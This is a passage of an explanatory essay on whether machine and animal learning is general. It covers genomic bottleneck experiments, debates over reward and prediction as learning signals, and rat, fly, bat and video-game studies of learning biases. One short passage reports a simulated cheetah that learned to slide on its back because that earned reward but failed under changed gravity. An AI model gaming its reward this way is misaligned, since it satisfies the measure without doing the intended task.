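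Zador calls this limit the **genomic bottleneck**. He suggests that rules compact enough to fit within it tend to be generic, and therefore more likely to work in new situations. For example, the visual and auditory cortices have fairly similar wiring, although they process different senses. He also notes that one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so our genome could have been larger, and its small size may be an advantage. This is weak evidence, because the lungfish's extra DNA may not encode anything about how to wire a brain.

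The error bound from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much a bottleneck could help. As a crude assumption, count each ancestor's life as one independent example. To guarantee that error in new lives is at most 10 percentage points higher than error in past ones, a design of 6 billion bits needs about 200 billion examples. A design that listed every connection at 37 bits each would need about 130 quadrillion. But the bound applies only to new lives of the same kind as the old ones, so it doesn't cover things our ancestors never did, such as attending medical school.

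### Experiments with a bottleneck

Shuvaev and colleagues built a bottleneck into ordinary machine learning. A small network, representing the genome, takes the labels of two neurons in a larger network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The team trained the larger network briefly on a task, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connections, rebuilt the larger network from the small one's output, and repeated the cycle.

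For recognising handwritten digits, 1,973 numbers in the small networks replaced 636,010 in the large one. The rebuilt network got 94% of digits right before any further training, compared with about 98% for a fully trained network. A version rebuilt from only 613 numbers got 79% right. So a small "genome" can carry a lot of inborn skill. The team also tested whether the inherited wiring helped with a new task.

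| Inherited from | New task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | Pictures of clothing | Somewhat slower than starting from scratch |
| Photographs, all nine layers | House numbers | As good as copying the full network, with 92 times fewer numbers |
| Photographs, first layer only | House numbers | 50% correct after 3.2 passes through the data, against 4.8 when copied directly |
| Photographs, last two layers | House numbers | Slower than starting from scratch |
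| Running, for a simulated cheetah | Running with gravity 50% stronger | Poor at first, then faster to improve than a direct copy |

The bottleneck helped in the first layers of an image network, which detect simple features that many kinds of picture share. Inheriting the last layers, which are more specific to the original task, did harm. The cheetah did better for a different reason. Without compression, it often learned tricks such as sliding on its back, which earned a good reward but failed when gravity changed. The compressed networks learned to run normally.

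These results give some support to Zador, who was on the team, but the new tasks were all similar to the old ones. Compression also didn't make the networks learn faster. The network for photographs started at 76% correct instead of 10%, then improved at the same rate as a network that had reached 76% by ordinary training. Human generality is mostly the ability to learn, so a better start explains only part of it.

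*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to two memory tasks. One is detecting whether the latest digit in a stream matches the digit a given number of steps back, and the other is working out whether the sum of the last few digits is odd or even. The network gains a module for each extra step it must remember. With 80 neurons per module, ordinary training has to set 6,400 more connections each time, whereas the small generating network stays nearly the same size. Among networks with smaller modules, the generated ones also tolerated random noise in their connections better. The experiment doesn't test whether the generated networks could learn a different kind of task.

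A simulated evolution experiment comes closer to Zador's argument. *L-System Genetic Encoding for Scalable Neural Network Evolution* (2026) compares simulated food-gatherers whose genes list every connection with others whose genes contain compact growth rules. After 1,000 generations, the best gatherers with growth rules collected an average of 3,802 pieces of food, 2.74 times as many as the best with lists, which collected 1,388. In a maze new to both kinds, the ratio rose to 5.82. One would expect this if compact genes favour general rules, but the maze test used only the four best populations of each kind, and the task was still to find food.

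All of this evidence comes from computers. If a bottleneck does make learners broader, developers can use one too.

### Abilities that nobody selected for

Natural selection favored our ancestors for having offspring, not for doing calculus, as Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* on the If Anyone Builds It website. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale can swim miles below the surface. People have flown faster and dived deeper in machines, although their distant ancestors seldom built anything more complicated than a spear. Yudkowsky's page *general intelligence* similarly notes that bees build hives by instinct and beavers build dams, but a person can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside.

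On this account, humans can build aeroplanes because selection favoured something useful for finding food and outwitting neighbours that turned out to have many other uses. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the route to each place she needs, and Beth learns the map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but only Beth can find her way to somewhere new, avoid traffic or design streets for another town. If selection happened to produce minds more like Beth's, those minds could do many things that selection never rewarded.

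Human evolution counts against the idea that developers must train a model on a task to make it skilled at that task. Number of offspring is about as narrow a criterion as one could choose, yet selecting for it produced people who do physics. So a narrow learning signal doesn't necessarily produce a narrow learner. Karpathy could fairly reply that selection applied this criterion in extremely varied circumstances. But then the training scope explains the breadth, and developers can widen that scope.

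The by-product argument shows only that a narrow criterion *can* produce broad ability. Spiders and chimpanzees evolved under the same criterion as humans, yet they learn far fewer kinds of things. Chimpanzees do so despite sharing about 95% of our DNA, according to Yudkowsky. Experiments are needed to find out whether training a model to predict text or pass software tests also produces abilities as broad as ours.

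### Worlds that no sample represents

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make a much stronger claim than Karpathy does. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, they argue that no machine will ever have general intelligence, because intelligence has to work in open-ended surroundings that no training sample can represent. Jobst Landgrebe, who runs a technology company in Cologne, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, set out the argument at length in their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. According to the University at Buffalo, they believe nobody could engineer a machine to rival even a crow.

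Their argument uses the idea of **ergodicity**. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all the histories that could have happened:

$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \int_0^T X(t)\,dt = \mathbb{E}[X]$$

Here $X(t)$ is the quantity of interest at time $t$ in a single history, and $\mathbb{E}[X]$ is its average over all possible histories. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of water in an undisturbed bottle. If you could follow one molecule for long enough, you would find it equally often in every part of the bottle, just as a snapshot would show molecules spread evenly through it.

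They take an example from the physicist Ole Peters of a process that isn't ergodic. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two is 1.05, so wealth averaged over all players grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply wealth by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$, a loss of about 5% a round. If everyone starts with \$100, the average after 100 rounds is about \$13,150, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. Only about 14% of players are ahead, and a few of them are rich enough to pull up the average. As with the ten dangers, multiplying chances has a very different effect from adding them.

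Machine learning normally assumes that training examples and later inputs come from the same fixed distribution. If they don't, low error in training doesn't guarantee low error afterwards. Landgrebe and Smith say that human life always violates this assumption, because people and their surroundings are complex systems that aren't ergodic.

The gamble doesn't support this conclusion. A learner that watched one player for a few hundred rounds could work out both multipliers and their probabilities, and then predict that most players will go broke. It could do this because the rule that changes wealth stays the same, even though wealth isn't ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith concede that the example does not generalise to real complex systems. They need a world whose rules keep changing. Simon's (2023) *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* lists other features from their account of complex systems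 that fit this requirement better, such as parts that can change type or take on new functions.

Economies and conversations may well be like that. But a learner can still do well without the guarantee if it has picked up regularities that persist, and some usually do even when much has changed, as they did for the astronauts on the Moon. Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines won't cope with sequences of tokens that are absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false, because language models cope with the long emails that users paste in, and almost all of those are such sequences. Landgrebe and Smith must mean something stronger, such as text from a process unlike any in the training data, and then the argument depends on how unlike it has to be.

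### Would the argument rule out brains?

A brain also learns from a limited sample. It has one lifetime of experience and whatever its ancestors' lives left in the genome, and neither includes future events. The blog Astral Codex Ten makes a general complaint about people who cite a mathematical result against true intelligence and can't explain why it "doesn't rule out the existence of humans".

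Landgrebe and Smith answer that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", which is what they mean by intelligence. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, calls their reasoning the Coping Argument. On this argument, brains cope with complex systems that nobody can adequately model, so they aren't computing with a model.

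Brains do seem to have had some preparation. Zador argues that animals function soon after birth because selection on many quadrillions of individuals shaped their wiring. In the toy model of evolution described earlier, selection produced creatures that could handle new inputs only when the starting population had a suitable bias. People presumably cope with a new situation because something in it resembles what they or their ancestors met before, and a machine could use the same resemblance.

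Landgrebe and Smith don't claim that the brain is more than physical, and they accept that a computer could calculate what a complex system will do if someone knew its equations and starting state. They object that nobody could obtain these for a brain, which has roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles, and that training a network won't find an adequate model either. But natural selection produced the brain without those equations, from a limited sample of past lives. Landgrebe and Smith need to explain why training could never produce anything as capable, and calling what the brain does "intelligence" doesn't explain it.

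William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, argues in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that current mathematics can't model the brain perfectly, and that a machine doesn't need a perfect model to be as capable as a person. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. People drive without that reliability and have accidents, so a car that had fewer serious accidents would be good enough, even if some of them were of a new kind. The same standard should apply to other tasks. People often deal badly with an unpredictable world, and a machine only has to do about as well as they do.

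### What models inherit from human writing

A language model may not need to go through anything like evolution, because it can learn from what evolved minds have written. People have written down how to prove theorems, fix boilers and treat infections, and developers train models on much of that writing. Even if only natural selection could have produced the first general minds, later ones might be able to copy them. Karpathy accepts much of this. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, quotes him as saying developers are building "ghosts or spirits" rather than animals, because they train models to imitate people instead of running evolution.

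Landgrebe and Smith, replying to their critics in *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do*, say that language models don't know anything and "merely compute" the most likely sequence of symbols. Even if that's true, we can't infer from it which tasks a model can do. If generality is the range of tasks a system can do, then a system that computes the right symbols for a wide range of tasks is general over that range, whether or not it knows anything.

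Their better objection, in the 2026 paper, is that much human skill is never written down. People can't fully describe how they keep their balance or catch a ball, and Landgrebe and Smith say that no relevant training data for this kind of practical intelligence could ever exist. They may be largely right about text, but developers aren't limited to text. The simulated cheetah learned to run from rewards alone, without any description of running.

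Writing can also pass on people's results without the abilities that produced them. A model could learn thousands of standard solutions, as Alice learned her routes, and fail when a problem needs a new one. In the same interview, from October 2025, Karpathy said that coding agents did well on routine code, which is common on the internet, but were of little use on his project nanochat, which he had written in an unusual way. According to Willison's extracts, they kept misreading the code because they remembered too many of the usual ways of doing things. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, so the example is weak evidence of what they can do now. It still shows how imitation can fail, because the large amount of human code the agents had learned from led them to expect the wrong program.

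## The view that the learning signal sets the limit

The trouble that Karpathy's coding agents had with nanochat fits a general argument that a learner picks up only what its learning signal rewards, whatever else its data contain. The argument starts from how a neural network learns. At each step, the simplest kind of training changes every weight by

$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}$$

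- $w_i$ is one of the network's weights, and $\Delta w_i$ is the change to it.
- $L$ is the loss, the number that training tries to reduce.
- $\partial L/\partial w_i$ is how fast the loss rises as that weight increases.
- $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step.

If a small change to a weight would make no difference to the loss, the derivative is zero and training leaves the weight unchanged. The same goes for any combination of weights. So training does not directly improve an ability that never affects the loss. The network will have that ability only if it was there at the start or arises as a side effect of learning something that does affect the loss.

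### Cows on the beach

Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels, and in its training photographs every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. It labels a photograph "cow" if the score $a s + b g$ is positive. Here $s$ is +1 for a cow-shaped animal and −1 for a camel-shaped one, $g$ is +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and training adjusts the weights $a$ and $b$.

In every training photograph $s$ equals $g$, so the score is $(a+b)s$ and the loss depends only on the sum $a+b$. A classifier that uses only shape ($a=3$, $b=0$) has the same loss as one that uses only the ground ($a=0$, $b=3$). Each training step also changes $a$ and $b$ by the same amount, so if training starts with $a=0$ and $b=1$, $b$ stays 1 greater than $a$. A cow on a beach then scores $a-b=-1$, and the classifier labels it a camel. Training on more photographs of the same kind wouldn't change that.

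The result is worse if the ground is easier to see than the animal. If $g$ is ±2 instead of ±1 and both weights start at zero, $b$ grows twice as fast as $a$, and the cow on the beach scores $a-2b=-3a$. Longer training makes the classifier more confident in the wrong answer.

Adding some photographs of cows on beaches would help, because a model that relied on the ground would then make errors. The learning signal would still be classification error, so what a model learns from a signal also depends on the training scope.

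The signal can matter just as much when the scope stays the same. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. In his *Response to Blake Richards*, Byrnes points out that with a different reward it would have become superhuman at suicide chess, in which players try to lose all their pieces.

The argument so far covers which abilities training directly improves, but not how many others develop as side effects. Natural selection for offspring produced a great many abilities this way. Researchers disagree about which signal would do the same for a machine.

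### Is reward enough?

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021), in *Reward is enough*, argue that one simple reward can produce general intelligence if the environment is rich enough. In their example, a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to store them, remember where they are, and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. It therefore needs no separate rewards for perception, memory or social skill.

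They also think the choice of reward matters little. Suppose an agent gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent machinery and eventually start a company. Their main example of a working system is AlphaZero, whose only reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss at the end of the game. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames in Go as separate problems. AlphaZero became good at all of them, and at combining them, by learning from that one reward.

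Herbert Roitblat complains in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the thesis is so vague as to be almost meaningless, and that its supporters repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. He has a point about one part of the thesis, the claim that if an ability would earn an agent more reward, the behaviour that earns the most reward must include that ability. This is close to true by definition, and would hold even if the reward were for collecting pebbles.

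Whether an agent learning by trial and error would ever find that behaviour is a separate question. Silver and colleagues conjecture that a powerful one would, but they offer no guarantee about how much experience it would need, which they say depends on the agent's inductive biases. They note that a large collection of recordings of squirrels gathering nuts would hardly teach a machine to build a nut harvester. Squirrels, however, learn from real nuts and real hunger, and they haven't built a harvester either, even though it would get them more nuts. Silver and colleagues can reply that a squirrel's brain has limited capacity, but this would mean that a rich environment and a reward aren't enough without the right learner.

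A different objection is that the reward is a single number. Peter Vamplew, Cameron Foale and Richard Dazeley replied to the paper with *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (2022), and a journal article, *Scalar reward is not enough*, argues for vector rewards, with a separate number for each objective. If a delivery robot scores 8 for speed and 2 for safety on one route, and 5 for each on another, both routes earn 10. A robot that receives only the total has no reason to learn which route is safer, and it will have to start learning again if its owner later decides that safety should count double. Silver and colleagues say that one number can represent any weighted combination of objectives, which is true as long as the weights are known in advance and stay the same.

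### Human judgement as a ceiling

In their later paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) grant that training on human writing has made language models remarkably general. These models can do tasks ranging from writing poetry to medical diagnosis, whereas earlier reinforcement learning had mostly mastered games and other simulated tasks with clear scores. But Silver and Sutton argue that a system that learns only from people is unlikely to get far beyond what people know. A system trained on the human reasoning of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these ways of thinking by testing it against the world.

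Silver and Sutton see the same problem when people supply the rewards. An expert who scores a cake recipe by reading it is guessing at the result, and a system trained on such scores can't discover a good recipe that the expert wrongly thinks is bad. They call this an "impenetrable ceiling". They prefer what they call grounded rewards, which measure what happened. Examples include the opinion of someone who has eaten the cake, an exam result, and the measured strength of a new material.

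Their best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that earned a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by attempting proofs and testing them with a proof checker. About 99.9% of its proofs were therefore its own.

The limit is probably higher than this argument implies. A judge can often recognise good work that she couldn't have done herself, so a system trained on her scores could become better than she is, though only up to the point where she can no longer recognise improvements. The argument also applies only to systems that learn entirely from people, and developers now reward language models for correct answers and passing tests as well.

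Each human task is one that some person can do, so a system limited to the level of the best people in every field would still be more general over those tasks than anyone alive. The ceiling would limit its generality only over a wider range of tasks, including proving theorems nobody has proved and making materials nobody has made.

Using grounded rewards raises the problem of how to choose them. Silver and Sutton suggest a network that turns the user's goal into a reward. If the goal is to improve fitness, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, then adjust the mixture if the user is unhappy. *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that Silver and Sutton don't explain which observations should become rewards, or which should take priority when two conflict. For example, getting up at five to run adds steps but reduces sleep. Games like Go have rules that settle these questions,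 which are often the hard part of other tasks.

### Predicting what comes next

LeCun would rather have machines learn mainly by predicting what they see and hear, partly because prediction provides more feedback. A game of chess ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so its result carries at most 1.6 bits of information, however long the game was. One second of video, at 25 frames of 256 by 256 pixels, has about 1.6 million pixels to check predictions against, although many are easy to guess from their neighbours. A system that predicts well must have learned something about how objects move and what happens when they collide. LeCun thinks people plan using a mental model of the world that includes this knowledge.

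A system can learn to predict any part of its input, not only the next item in a sequence. Adam Marblestone, who worked on neuroscience at Google DeepMind and now runs Convergent Research, discussed this with Patel in *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025). He suggested that each area of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, might learn to predict any part of its input from any other part, such as sights from sounds or a missing middle from the two ends. Nobody knows whether the cortex works this way. Marblestone said the idea was close to LeCun's energy-based models, which score how well any combination of things fits together.

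Accurate prediction doesn't give a system a reason to do one thing rather than another. A system that predicts a ball will fall can correct itself by observing where the ball went, but after it decides whether to catch the ball, it never observes a "right action" to compare with its choice. Byrnes makes this point about training in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, writing that training does not adjust the channel through which the system acts. Choosing actions that keep prediction errors low wouldn't solve the problem, because an animal could do that very well by sitting in a dark, silent room until it starved.

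Language models, which learn by prediction and can then give advice or write programs, seem to be an exception because the text they predict is full of actions that people chose for their own reasons. A model that predicts those actions can copy them. Video of waves on a beach contains no such actions to copy. This view is compatible with LeCun's plan, in which a system uses its predictions to pursue a goal, but the goal has to come from something other than prediction.

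Prediction error can also give too little weight to details that matter. A snake in the grass might cover 300 of the 65,536 pixels in a frame, so blurring it would barely increase a predictor's error. Similarly, a weakness that rarely shows up in a language model adds little to its training loss.

Training a language model to predict the next word may affect how it performs other tasks. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that we should study any intelligent system by asking what problem it developed to solve. For example, Clark's nutcrackers, which bury thousands of seeds a year, remember places better than related scrub jays, which depend much less on buried food. People get bad backs partly because our ancestors' spines evolved for walking on four legs. Similarly, a language model is still a next-word predictor when it solves equations, so McCoy and colleagues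 expected it to do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if likelihood is irrelevant to the problem. Their experiments on two models supported this.

This claim is more modest than the argument from the loss, because a model may be able to do a task even if it does it unevenly. McCoy and colleagues left later stages of training out of their analysis because next-word prediction took up far more of the training. That reason weakens as developers do more reinforcement learning.

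### The brain's many signals

Byrnes thinks the brain combines prediction with a large set of innate rewards. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, he divides the brain into two parts. One part starts out useless to the animal and becomes useful through learning. It includes the cortex and striatum, which together make up about 80% of the brain's volume, and the cerebellum, which makes up about 10%. The other part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth and supplies the drives and reflexes. His claim that more than 90% of the brain learns from scratch is a hypothesis, and he isn't sure how many neuroscientists would agree.

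On this account, a brain that learns from scratch still gets its learning rules and large-scale wiring from genes, as an untrained network gets them from its developers. The hypothesis is hard to test on babies, because a three-month-old has already had about 4 million waking seconds in which to learn, and researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns really copy adults who stick out their tongues.

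Marblestone develops the idea in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. Survival and reproduction would make poor rewards for an individual animal, because it would be dead or childless before it could learn from failing at either. Evolution therefore built in rewards that come earlier, such as food, warmth, play, exploration and company. Marblestone says the learning parts of a squirrel's brain have much the same structure as ours, but different rewards lead squirrels to bury nuts and people to learn language and social deception.

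There is some direct evidence for specialised learning signals. Young songbirds memorise an older bird's song and then practise it thousands of times. Some of their dopamine neurons respond when a note comes out closer to the memorised song or further from it. When the bird sings to a possible mate, the same circuits suppress this error signal, so the bird does not correct itself. Even fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of their learning centre.

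Innate rewards of this kind might make an animal a specialist. A beaver that enjoys picking up sticks, for example, will learn about dams. Byrnes's explanation of how drives become attached to new ideas suggests why people would be different. When someone flinches at a small dark thing running towards her, the flinch is innate, but another part of her brain learns to predict it, using everything she knows. If the idea of a spider helps to predict flinching, the word "spider" can come to frighten her too. In the same way, she could feel ashamed of a bad proof in front of a mathematician she admires, although she has no innate reaction to proofs or mathematicians. Drives for status, company and exploration could therefore reward learning in almost any field.

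If this is right, it helps explain how a fixed set of signals could support very general learning. The idea is still speculative. Asterisk concedes that the biology and algorithms are not fully worked out, and that testing them would probably require large brain-mapping projects.

### When the result comes a month later

In his 2022 interview, Richards also raised the problem of connecting an action with a result felt a month later. He said that AI systems of the time couldn't do this.

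A simple model shows why it is difficult to learn from final results alone. Suppose a project involves 100 independent choices, and each one adds 1 to the final result if it is good and subtracts 1 if it is bad. A learner that sees only the final result has to compare many projects to find out whether a particular choice helped, because the other 99 choices vary as well. It would need about 400 projects, more than most people run in a lifetime, before the effect of one choice was twice as large as the typical error in estimating it. With 10,000 choices, it would need about 40,000 projects.

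Silver and colleagues answer that a learner can produce extra signals for itself along the way. It learns to estimate how much reward is still to come, and then treats any sudden change in the estimate as news:

$$\delta = r + V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the estimate before an action, $V(s')$ is the estimate after it, and $r$ is any reward received in between. If a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 60% before a move and 20% after it, $\delta$ is −0.4. The program can attribute the drop to that move without waiting for the game to end. The activity of some dopamine neurons closely parallels $\delta$, so brains may use a similar method.

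A chess program can learn to estimate which positions are promising by playing millions of games, but a person can't live through millions of careers to make similar estimates. People also connect distant causes and effects by reasoning. A gardener whose tulips fail in April may remember that she planted them in wet soil in October, and she can suspect the soil after a single failure. To do so, she has to know how bulbs rot, which a model of the world could provide but a reward alone could not.

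### Why people need less data

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He didn't expect much larger models to solve this. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he thought scaling up another 100-fold would make a difference but wouldn't transform what AI can do.

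According to TeamDay's summary of the interview, *Ilya Sutskever on Why Models Still Can't Generalize Like Humans*, one of Sutskever's examples is that a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. That figure leaves out the more than 70,000 waking hours a sixteen-year-old has already spent seeing, moving and watching other people, all of which evolution had prepared her to do. Mathematics and programming are better examples, because evolution can hardly have prepared anyone for them specifically. *Ilya Sutskever on Superintelligence* reports that he drew this conclusion himself, and that he thinks machine learning is missing some principle, which he wouldn't disclose.

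He did suggest that emotions might work as a built-in estimate of how well things are going, like $V$ in the formula. He mentioned a patient who could no longer process emotions after a stroke and became unable to make decisions. Marblestone has a similar view. He told Patel that machine learning researchers like mathematically simple signals, such as next-word prediction, whereas evolution may have built many signals for different brain areas and switched them on at different ages, like a curriculum. He called this a hunch. Sutton instead thinks people do better because they never stop learning from what happens to them, while a language model usually carries little or nothing over from one conversation to the next.

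These explanations could all be partly right. None of the three men has shown how much of the human advantage his explanation accounts for, and this would be hard to show in people because nobody can switch off their drives one at a time.

### What experiments could show

With machines, researchers can change the signal and keep everything else the same. The accounts then make different predictions.

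| Account | Experiment | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Only what affects the loss gets trained | Add more photographs of cows on grass, or a few of cows on beaches | Only the photographs on beaches teach the classifier to rely on shape |
| A simple reward is enough | Keep the reward and make the environment richer | The agent's abilities broaden |
| Human judgement sets a ceiling | Replace experts' scores with measured results | The system passes the level at which it had stalled |
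| Predicting the senses builds a model of the world | Train on video before a new physical task | The system needs much less trial and error |
| Systems bear the marks of their training problem | Set equally hard problems whose answers are common or rare in text | Next-word predictors do worse when the answer is rare |
| Brains learn fast because of many innate signals | Give the same network several specific signals, timed to its progress | It learns from less data |

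Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is attempting a large test of reward by scaling up reinforcement learning with no pre-training and no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by its investor Sequoia Capital. If its agents became good at a wide range of human tasks, that would be strong evidence that a learner doesn't need human writing to be general. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the environments might have been too simple.

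The clearest disagreement is over how much the choice of reward matters. Silver and colleagues expect agents in a rich enough world to develop similar abilities whether they are rewarded for collecting pebbles or food. Byrnes and Marblestone expect the details of the reward to strongly affect what an agent learns and how quickly. Researchers could test this by giving copies of one agent different rewards in the same world, then measuring how fast each copy learns a task that none of them was rewarded for.

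## How general human and animal learning is in experiments

In the early twentieth century, many psychologists thought that learning followed the same laws whatever an animal was learning, so they could discover all of these laws by studying rats pressing levers or pigeons pecking keys. Keller and Marian Breland, former students of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, began to doubt this when they trained raccoons, ducks, chickens and piglets for amusement parks. Domjan (2015) recounts in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* that their animals repeatedly behaved in ways that contradicted the laws. Later experiments tested more directly whether natural selection had produced general learners or learners specialized for particular problems.

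### Sickness and shock

In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats a drinking spout that delivered sweetened water and set off a light and a noise at every lick. They then made some rats sick and shocked the feet of others. When they later tested the taste separately from the light and noise, the rats that had been sick mainly avoided the taste, and the rats that had been shocked mainly avoided the light and noise. If tastes were easier to learn about in general, the taste would have had the stronger effect in both groups.

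The experiment had no control groups, though. A rat that has just been sick might be wary of any new taste, even if it hasn't linked that taste with sickness. Domjan and his student Van Miller found that rats avoided a new taste 35 minutes after an injection of lithium, which makes them ill, but not six hours after one. Shock had a similar brief effect on their reaction to new lights and noises.

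To rule this out, Miller and Domjan trained each rat only once. The rat licked a spout that produced either a flash of light or a sweet taste, and then it received either lithium or a shock. The next day it received the other, so every rat in these groups experienced both. In a test several days later, rats almost completely avoided a taste that had come before sickness, or a light that had come before a shock. They showed no sign of learning the other two pairings.

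Adult rats might have learned from past meals that food affects the stomach, so Domjan and his colleagues tested pups one day after birth. The pups' eyes and ears were still closed, so the researchers used the feel of cardboard instead of the light. The pups showed the same pattern as adults, so the bias is probably mostly inherited. It isn't absolute, because rats can learn to link taste with shock under other conditions. Domjan counts fewer than a dozen studies that tested all four pairings, which is few for such a famous result.

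The bias may help rats learn from delayed results. Adult rats can link a taste with sickness that begins four to six hours later, although they see and hear many other things in between. A rat that connects sickness only with tastes has far fewer possible causes to consider. But the newborn pups had the bias and still failed to learn when the sickness came half an hour late, so learning from delayed sickness must also require something else, perhaps a better memory.

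### Evolving a bias

Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens produced a bias of this kind in fruit flies, in an experiment published in 2014. Flies could lay eggs at two sites that differed in colour and smell, and the bitter chemical quinine marked the site where eggs would not survive. According to *“Prepared learning” in bats* (2016), a researcher's blog post, they set up four artificial environments. In the first, colour always showed which site to avoid, and smell was only half as reliable. In the second, smell was the reliable cue. Both cues were reliable in one of the remaining environments and unreliable in the other. Ten populations evolved in each environment for 40 generations.

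Dunlap had reported the main result in her thesis, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009). Flies that evolved where smells were reliable learned better about smells than about colours, and the reverse held where colours were reliable. In another experiment, she varied how reliable a fly's experience was and how much the best action changed between generations. Whether flies evolved to learn depended on the combination of the two.

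In every world, selection favoured flies whose offspring survived, but the kind of learner it produced differed between worlds. This fits Karpathy's argument in one respect, because what selection produces depends on the demands animals face. However, the flies had only one problem to solve, so the experiment doesn't show whether more problems would have made them broader learners.

Such tuning is strong in wild *Glossophaga soricina*, a nectar-drinking bat that may visit the same flower 30 times in a night. These bats learn the location of food at once. But when a sphere always held food and a differently shaped object never did, and the two kept swapping places, the bats needed more than 5,000 trials to choose the sphere 85% of the time.

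Natterer's bat, which eats insects, does the opposite. One of these bats fell into a round bowl of mealworms and soon learned to look for food there. When the experimenter later offered the bat an empty round bowl and a square one holding about 250 live mealworms, she attacked the round one 20 times and the square one twice. Four more Natterer's bats later learned to link a shape with food. According to the blog post, nobody has yet tested many bat species with the same design, so some of the contrast may come from the different methods.

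*Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* treats the rats' bias as a setting of a general mechanism for learning associations. Selection can adjust this setting, just as it can adjust how quickly an animal learns or forgets. On that account, rats and bats could learn in much the same way and still find very different things easy to learn, so these results don't require a separate learning mechanism for each problem.

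### A video game without its usual meanings

People also rely on biases, even when they learn something as recent as a video game. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) designed a game in which a player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, and takes a key to a door. They didn't tell players the goal. They made versions of the game that looked different but had the same structure and the same shortest route to the door. A different group of 120 people, recruited online, played each version.

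| Version | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks instead of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with patterns resembling platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies and fire for ladders | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Patterned space, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
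| Plain blocks hidden among identical decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual clues to objects removed | 20 | 40 |

People saved a few minutes by knowing what a key is for. In the original game, nearly everyone picked up the key before going to the door, but only 42 of 120 did so when both were plain blocks. Broader assumptions mattered even more, such as the belief that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. Players' time rose to about three minutes when the game was turned on its side, so that things fell sideways, or when the arrow keys were reversed.

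To check whether the altered versions were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning program on similar versions of a smaller game. The program began with no knowledge of objects, and removing most of the clues did not significantly affect its performance. But it needed almost twice as many steps when things that looked alike no longer behaved alike. The assumption that similar-looking things behave alike is built into its convolutional network.

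People learned quickly even without the visual clues. In a simple first game, they made about 3,000 key presses a minute. At that rate, they would make about 60,000 presses in 20 minutes, while the program needed about 4 million to finish the smaller game. So recognizing familiar objects explains only part of the human advantage. The players still knew that things fall and that games have goals, and they may also have had a better way of learning. The 20-minute figure may overstate how quickly people learn, because so many gave up on the version without visual clues that the researchers raised the pay from \$1 to \$2.25.

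The experiment can't separate what evolution supplied from what people learned in childhood. People have to learn that keys open doors, but babies treat objects as connected wholes by the age of two months. Dubey and colleagues point out that the assumptions that mattered most in the game are also the ones babies acquire earliest. This is suggestive, but the experiment compared only four kinds of assumption. Two clearly mattered more than the others, and there is a one in six chance that those two would also be the earliest by coincidence.

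Strong assumptions can also hurt performance. In another game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess and walked straight to the princess, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden in the empty space around her, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Old brain areas with new jobs

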